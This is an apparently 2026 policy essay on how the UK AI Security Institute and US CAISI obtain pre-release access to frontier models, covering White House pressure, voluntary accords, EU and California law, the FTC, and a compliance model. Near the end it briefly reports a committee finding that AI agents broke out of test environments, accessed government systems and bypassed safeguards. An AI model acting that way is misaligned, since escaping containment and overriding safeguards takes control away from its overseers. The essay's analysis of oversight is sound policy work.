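The same White House influence soon affected AISI. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to Jones, this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Financial Times reported that the company had let comparable American organisations test the model (cited in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other partners.

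AISI still had some access. That same week it tested Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, and the British government publicly insisted that it was still collaborating closely with Anthropic.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to be complying, and neither company would comment.

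Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described the request as a second blow to AISI in a month.

The White House's request to test new models first can end pre-deployment testing by anyone else. The request formally left AISI free to test each model afterwards, but developers release new models every few weeks and don't like to wait. If the American review takes up to 30 days, a company must then either delay the launch further for AISI or let it test a model that is already on sale.

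On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision (Reuters' version is in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Telegraph's explanation, repeated in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), was that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal behind the scenes. The next day Narayan told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own models.

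The usual figure of 17 days measures the time between the two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the White House's request or its date. The gap was longer for Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos 5.1. The reported reversal came 40 days after its launch, and it is unclear whether AISI received the model even then.

AISI's testing was presumably as useful to Anthropic in September as it had been in July. But by September, cooperating would have meant disregarding a government that had forced the company's models offline three months earlier. The July incident might also have made Anthropic more cautious, but the company did not mention it when explaining the limits on Mythos 5.1. AISI regained its access through diplomacy between governments, so it can lose it again the same way.

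### The White House accord

On 29 September, while the request to withhold models was still in force, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called it only a start.

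The accord set no dates. On 9 October the administration's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and on 3 December the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies. By 31 December 2026 each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

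Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that these pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. Each company hires its own auditor, much as steamboat owners once shopped for a lenient inspector. Outsiders will at least be able to see by February which companies have missed a deadline. The pledges give no role to AISI or CAISI.

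### What the law compels

The European Union has the strongest legal power over frontier models. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These providers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

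Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through its API or other technical means, including source code. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

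This is much closer to a factory inspector's right of entry than anything AISI or CAISI has. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. They do not create a routine right to test a model before release, and a developer can keep its most powerful model for internal use or launch it elsewhere first.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to disclose safety information but gives state officials no right to test their models. Developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. They must also disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger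 of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Britain may go further with a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government tabled on 19 October 2026. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the clause's purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. The government would set the details later, through secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. In a critical commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

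Those readings differ considerably, and the secondary legislation will probably decide which is more accurate. A power to investigate after an incident would leave pre-deployment testing voluntary, as it is now. Even a broad power would be hard to enforce against a company with its models and staff in California if the White House told the company to refuse. The clause had not changed AISI's position by 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law.

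| Access or information | What it rests on | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's pre-deployment tests | The developer's consent, which the White House can discourage | No legal penalty |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Consent | No legal penalty, but possible pressure from the administration |
| US review under Executive Order 14409 | Consent on paper, pressure in practice | No stated penalty, but the government used export controls in June |
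| External auditors under the White House accord | Consent given under political pressure | No stated penalty |
| European Commission evaluations | Statute | A fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Reports under California's SB 53 | Statute, but with no access to the model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Inspections under the UK clause | Statute, if Parliament passes it | Depends on the final law and regulations |

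## Which of the historical methods AI safety institutes can use

The new clause may one day let British officials inspect AI companies, but for now AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, can only ask companies to cooperate. Earlier overseers in that position backed down in hard cases, publicised disobedience, found others to enforce their decisions, or made their approval valuable. The institutes have relied mainly on being useful to developers, which has worked for requests that are easy to grant but may not work for more burdensome ones.

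### Giving way to developers

AISI has already made some concessions. In 2025 ministers removed bias and free speech from its work, and it leaves developers to decide what to do about the flaws it finds. Such concessions can be worthwhile if the overseer keeps its jurisdiction, puts its findings on record and later uses its power against the same actor.

AISI kept its work on cyberattacks and weapons, which is probably its most important work for preventing catastrophes. It reports flaws to developers privately, but it has been blunt about the industry. On 29 November 2026 it warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Burnham read the passage to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. AISI is not known to have publicly found that one company's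 new model is too dangerous to sell, which is harder to do than giving a general warning.

CAISI has gained less, because Executive Order 14409 gave the National Security Agency (NSA) much of the jurisdiction that a cooperative start might have protected. In both countries, politicians made the main concessions. John Marshall could choose when to give way and when to press a claim, but the institutes' staff have much less control over those decisions.

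Conceding also works only if the stronger actor can accept oversight. Developers seem to object mostly to the cost. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to "pace the frontier", and Burnham told MPs that some people in the industry now thought intervention was necessary. Companies may be less keen on particular interventions that hurt them. Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained at the same hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

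The White House asked developers to withhold models from AISI in September, so AISI could not have prevented that by being gentler with Anthropic.

### What secrecy does to publicity

Publicity helps an overseer when outsiders learn what the overseer asked for and whether the stronger actor complied. For most AI tests, the public learns neither. Some of this secrecy is justified, partly because developers can train a model to pass a published test.

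The American scheme is much more secretive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the executive order gives no public definition of a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. There are also no published criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

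Under the Federation's proposal, federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory would act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. The government's standards agency, NIST, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Officials would get a second opinion, but outsiders would still seldom learn that a company had ignored it, so the chance of notice, q, in the compliance condition c ≤ qL + V would hardly change.

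An institute could publish much of its work without helping attackers. AISI could publish its recommendations and the replies to them, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does, but wait a few months after each release and omit details of any unfixed flaw. Developers would have to agree, since AISI cannot test without them. They might accept a simple count of requests met and refused, but a company that expected to refuse an important request would have good reason to object.

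State laws may supply some of the missing information. California's SB 53 already makes developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an approach in which companies design their own safeguards and government bodies check their claims. Once a company has published what it does, a tester who finds otherwise can point to the contradiction.

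### Buyers, insurers and European regulators

An institute that cannot punish developers may be able to rely on others who can, such as its government. The government could refuse to buy any model the institute had not tested, so a developer that avoided testing would lose sales without a court having to fine it. Britain alone is a fairly small customer for a global company, so the threat would be stronger if several governments made it together.

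Insurers might demand AI tests, as fire insurers once backed Underwriters Laboratories, but only if developers had to pay for the harm their models caused. Developers that expect to pay little for accidents have little reason to insure against them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

The European Union can compel access to models, and under its AI Act a panel of independent scientists can alert the European Commission to a systemic risk. AISI could prompt such an alert by publishing a finding, much as private lawyers brought European law to national judges who could apply it. But AISI would probably have to wait until the model was on sale in Europe, and its agreements with developers might bar it from sharing some of what it knew.

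### The FTC and broken safety promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public on 30 September 2026, a day after the White House accord, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The FTC had begun the inquiry that summer, and in October it subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

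The demands run to 50 pages for each company and cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

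The request for marketing materials fits a legal argument from 2023. In July that year, seven companies promised at the White House to test their models for a list of risks and to report what the models could and could not do. Many people called the promises unenforceable. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) disagreed, reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A company makes a promise to the public, for instance in a blog post or at a public event.
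2. The FTC asks what a reasonable consumer would take the whole message to mean, so vague wording gives the company only limited protection.
3. If the company does not do what it promised, the promise misled consumers.
4. The FTC can take action over a misleading promise even if no law required the company to make it.

The agency had already used this reasoning against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary privacy programme for European data. The FTC (2025) reports that it has also required companies to substantiate claims about AI safety. It also banned NGL Labs from offering anonymous messaging apps to children after the company claimed, allegedly falsely, that its AI filtered out cyberbullying.

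On this argument, the 2026 accord may be more than a moral commitment. A promise to hire an outside auditor by 31 December is specific enough for the FTC to check. If a company advertised a safeguard that an institute's testers had easily defeated, the test results could also become evidence. Developers might then share less with the institute. The same risk led the nuclear industry's INPO to keep its reports confidential.

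The threat has limits. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company violates that order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over misleading privacy assurances because it was already under such an order. Most of the agency's privacy cases end in settlements, so judges have seldom ruled on the limits of the argument. A company can also protect itself by promising less, which would leave the public knowing less about its safety work.

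The FTC also has aims of its own. In a proposed policy statement, the FTC (2026) argued that federal law can override state AI laws such as Colorado's. Anthropic warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to support that warning. The agency might punish a broken safety promise, but it might also choose its targets for political reasons, and a foreign institute would have no say in that choice.

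### Whether AISI will stay useful

Developers cooperate with AISI partly because its testers find flaws the developers want to know about. AISI may lose this advantage, because developers have far more computing power, pay higher salaries, and have models that are becoming very good at finding weaknesses. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Once models pass a test easily, AISI can't use it to tell which model is stronger, so it has to keep building harder tests.

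Government testers can still offer some things that developers cannot provide themselves. They can draw on secret intelligence about hostile states and terrorists, and compare models from rivals that would never show them to each other. They are also independent. A manufacturer in 1914 could have tested its own fire doors well, but insurers wanted a label from an independent tester.

AISI could therefore remain valuable after developers overtook it in technical skill, but only if customers, insurers or governments insisted on an independent test. Even then, developers might choose another tester, since Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits.

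### A month's delay

The compliance condition shows how these methods might combine. Suppose AISI asks a developer to delay a model by a month to fix a dangerous flaw. The figures here are invented. The delay would cost the company $200 million, net of what it gains by selling a safer model. If the company releases the model on time, it would lose AISI's future help, worth $50 million. There is also a 20 percent chance that outsiders learn it ignored AISI, in which case it would lose another $300 million in business and legal costs. Defiance has an expected cost of 0.2 × $300 million + $50 million = $110 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company releases the model on time.

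| Request | c | q | L | V | qL + V | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 200 | 0.2 | 300 | 50 | 110 | Releases |
| Private, for only ten days | 67 | 0.2 | 300 | 50 | 110 | Waits |
| Public | 200 | 0.9 | 300 | 50 | 320 | Waits |
| Public, but AISI's help is now worthless | 200 | 0.9 | 300 | 0 | 270 | Waits |
| Public, with a rival about to launch | 400 | 0.9 | 300 | 50 | 320 | Releases |
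| Public, with a rival about to launch and big customers demanding AISI's approval | 400 | 1 | 500 | 50 | 550 | Waits |

The private request would succeed through usefulness alone only if AISI's help were worth 140, nearly three times as much as in the example. Publicity works even when the help is worth nothing, but it fails when a rival is about to launch, which is also when a company is most likely to be cutting corners. A law that made every developer wait would help in that case even before anyone paid a fine, because the rival could no longer take the company's customers during the delay.

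If the company's own government would punish it for cooperating, that penalty adds to c. A penalty of 500 would make the company release the model in every row of the table.

### Voluntary testing or a legal duty

British ministers have so far resisted making testing compulsory. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to slow or regulate them. He said no country could pass such a law alone, and likened having rules but nobody to regulate to having all the players but no rules. Constantin reports that officials also fear AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

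This argument is serious because British companies would lose the model if its developer avoided Britain, and AISI would lose its chance to study it, while criminals abroad could still use it against British targets. There is also some precedent in Meta's 2024 statement that it would withhold a new version of its Llama models from the European Union, a much larger market than Britain, because regulation there was unpredictable. But Meta objected to European rules in general rather than to a duty to test, so the case only partly supports Reynolds.

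Others in and around the government want more. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, has called for testing before release to become the norm. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the business committee in September that the government was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration. One of Burnham's four proposed principles is that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies.

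The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues in *Guardrails for growth* that voluntary cooperation leaves too much to the companies. It does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that a company will disclose an incident, or that anybody will act when the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company does not. Among its ten gaps, the committee includes:

- no legal power to obtain access to models
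- no independent verification of companies' safety claims
- too few controls on training and on models that companies use internally before release
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommends action on all ten, and thinks Britain may also need a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

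Creating a separate regulator would let AISI remain a technical adviser. AISI's advice might also carry more weight, as INPO's did because a government regulator could close a nuclear plant. But AI companies might not trust AISI to keep its findings from a British regulator, and a company can move a model out of the country, which a utility can't do with a nuclear plant.

Reynolds's position also has a weakness. AISI lost early access in September although no British law had prompted the loss, so avoiding legislation does not guarantee access, even if legislation could give developers another reason to withhold it. Constantin reports Byrne's argument that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That suggests starting with compulsory incident reports and a power to stop sales, since neither depends on a developer handing over an unreleased model. But stopping sales in Britain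 would do little about a model used from abroad.

### Assurance firms, certifiers and insurers

AISI could also depend less on early access by helping other organisations to test AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to put it at the centre of an industry of British assurance firms, which check whether AI systems are safe and reliable. AISI's Inspect software could become the common standard. AISI would help to set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify those that met them. Government contracts would give those firms early customers.

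They cite figures that value the industry at more than £1 billion a year, and a government estimate that this could reach nearly £20 billion by 2030 with the right support. The 2030 figure is as much a hope as a forecast. A stronger argument for the plan is that the White House cannot easily take it away. Companies and governments could adopt AISI's methods without AISI inspecting anything itself, much as American states adopted the mechanical engineers' boiler code.

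But assurance firms, like AISI now, would need developers' permission to test unreleased frontier models. A firm that checks how a hospital uses AI may do valuable work without learning whether the next model can design a weapon. Ministers would also have to widen AISI's remit, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff.

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a larger reward for developers. The government would license private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This protection could be worth a great deal to developers, so V would be high even though joining would be voluntary. Private certifiers might also hire experts and update their standards faster than a government agency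 could.

Developers might choose the most lenient certifier, as steamboat owners chose their inspectors after 1838. Ball relies on government supervision of the certifiers to prevent this. That is a better safeguard than the steamboat law had, but the supervisors would need enough expertise to recognise a weak certificate, and governments already struggle to hire people with that expertise.

Compulsory insurance would start from the opposite position on liability. Trout, whose 2025 paper on regulation by insurance also covers frontier AI, favours a carefully designed mandate focused on catastrophic losses. It would encourage a specialist insurer or one the developers owned jointly, and would stop a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Each company would then have a reason to worry about the others' safety, as nuclear operators do.

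Insurers can provide this discipline only if developers face large claims, and Ball's certificates would remove some of those claims. A government could combine the two by protecting certified developers from ordinary misuse claims and requiring them to carry insurance for catastrophes. Insurers would still have to price coverage for disasters that have never happened, and a bad enough disaster could bankrupt them.

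### An international agency

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most capable AI projects. Burnham plans to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee is gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety.

An agency with both American and Chinese members could make developers in both countries wait for a test, which no national institute can do. Waiting would then be less of a disadvantage, because developers in one country would not fall behind those in the other. Such an agency would also make it harder for one government to decide who could test a model.

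The IAEA's history suggests that governments would first want something in return for accepting inspections, and could still shut inspectors out later, as Iran has. AI models are also harder to count than uranium, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can copy them again. An agency would probably have to monitor large data centres instead. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to consider research on verification, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers and could act as an honest broker. This research would be useful even if the treaty took years, because negotiators can't promise inspections until someone has worked out how to do them.

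### Whether the institutes have enough time

Britain's factory inspectors waited 11 years for the rules that made their work effective, and the FDA waited 32 years for its first power over new drugs. AISI is three years old. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A few months earlier, none of the update's forecasters had put the odds of this happening before 2029 above 50%. A forecast that changes this much so quickly is hard to rely on, but AISI also warned in its letter to Burnham that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development.

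If that continues, the slower methods look much less promising. A court can build public support over decades of accepted decisions, but an institute may have time for only a few rounds of testing before the models change completely. The danger could also arise before release, when a company uses a new model internally to build the next one. Experts working inside the companies, as Burnham suggested, would see more of this than AISI does now. But they could also come to think like the staff around them, a known risk with the Boeing employees who checked planes on the government's behalf.

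Differences in jurisdiction further weaken the comparison with earlier overseers. The mills Leonard Horner inspected were in Lancashire, where he could at least bring their owners before a magistrate. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. More agreements between AISI and the companies would not prevent another interruption like September's, because the companies are accountable to the US government first. California can regulate the developers based there, but the federal government may try to override its laws.

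The best reply to these objections is that politics can speed up too, because AI incidents are now frequent. The business committee's report describes AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

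Parliament has begun to move faster. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) reports that former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told MPs on 13 October about the safety concerns that led them to leave. The committee published its ten gaps five weeks later, and Burnham announced his principles 12 days after that. Congress, by contrast, took 12 years to adopt a committee's remedy for steamboat explosions.

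Having a proposal ready helped the drug regulators when disaster struck, and Britain now has a proposal too. AISI could strengthen it by recording each time it lacked access or a developer rejected its advice, as Horner recorded the tricks mill-owners used to evade the law. But incidents have not yet persuaded the government to act on the committee's main demands. Eighteen days after the report came out, Reynolds said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty.
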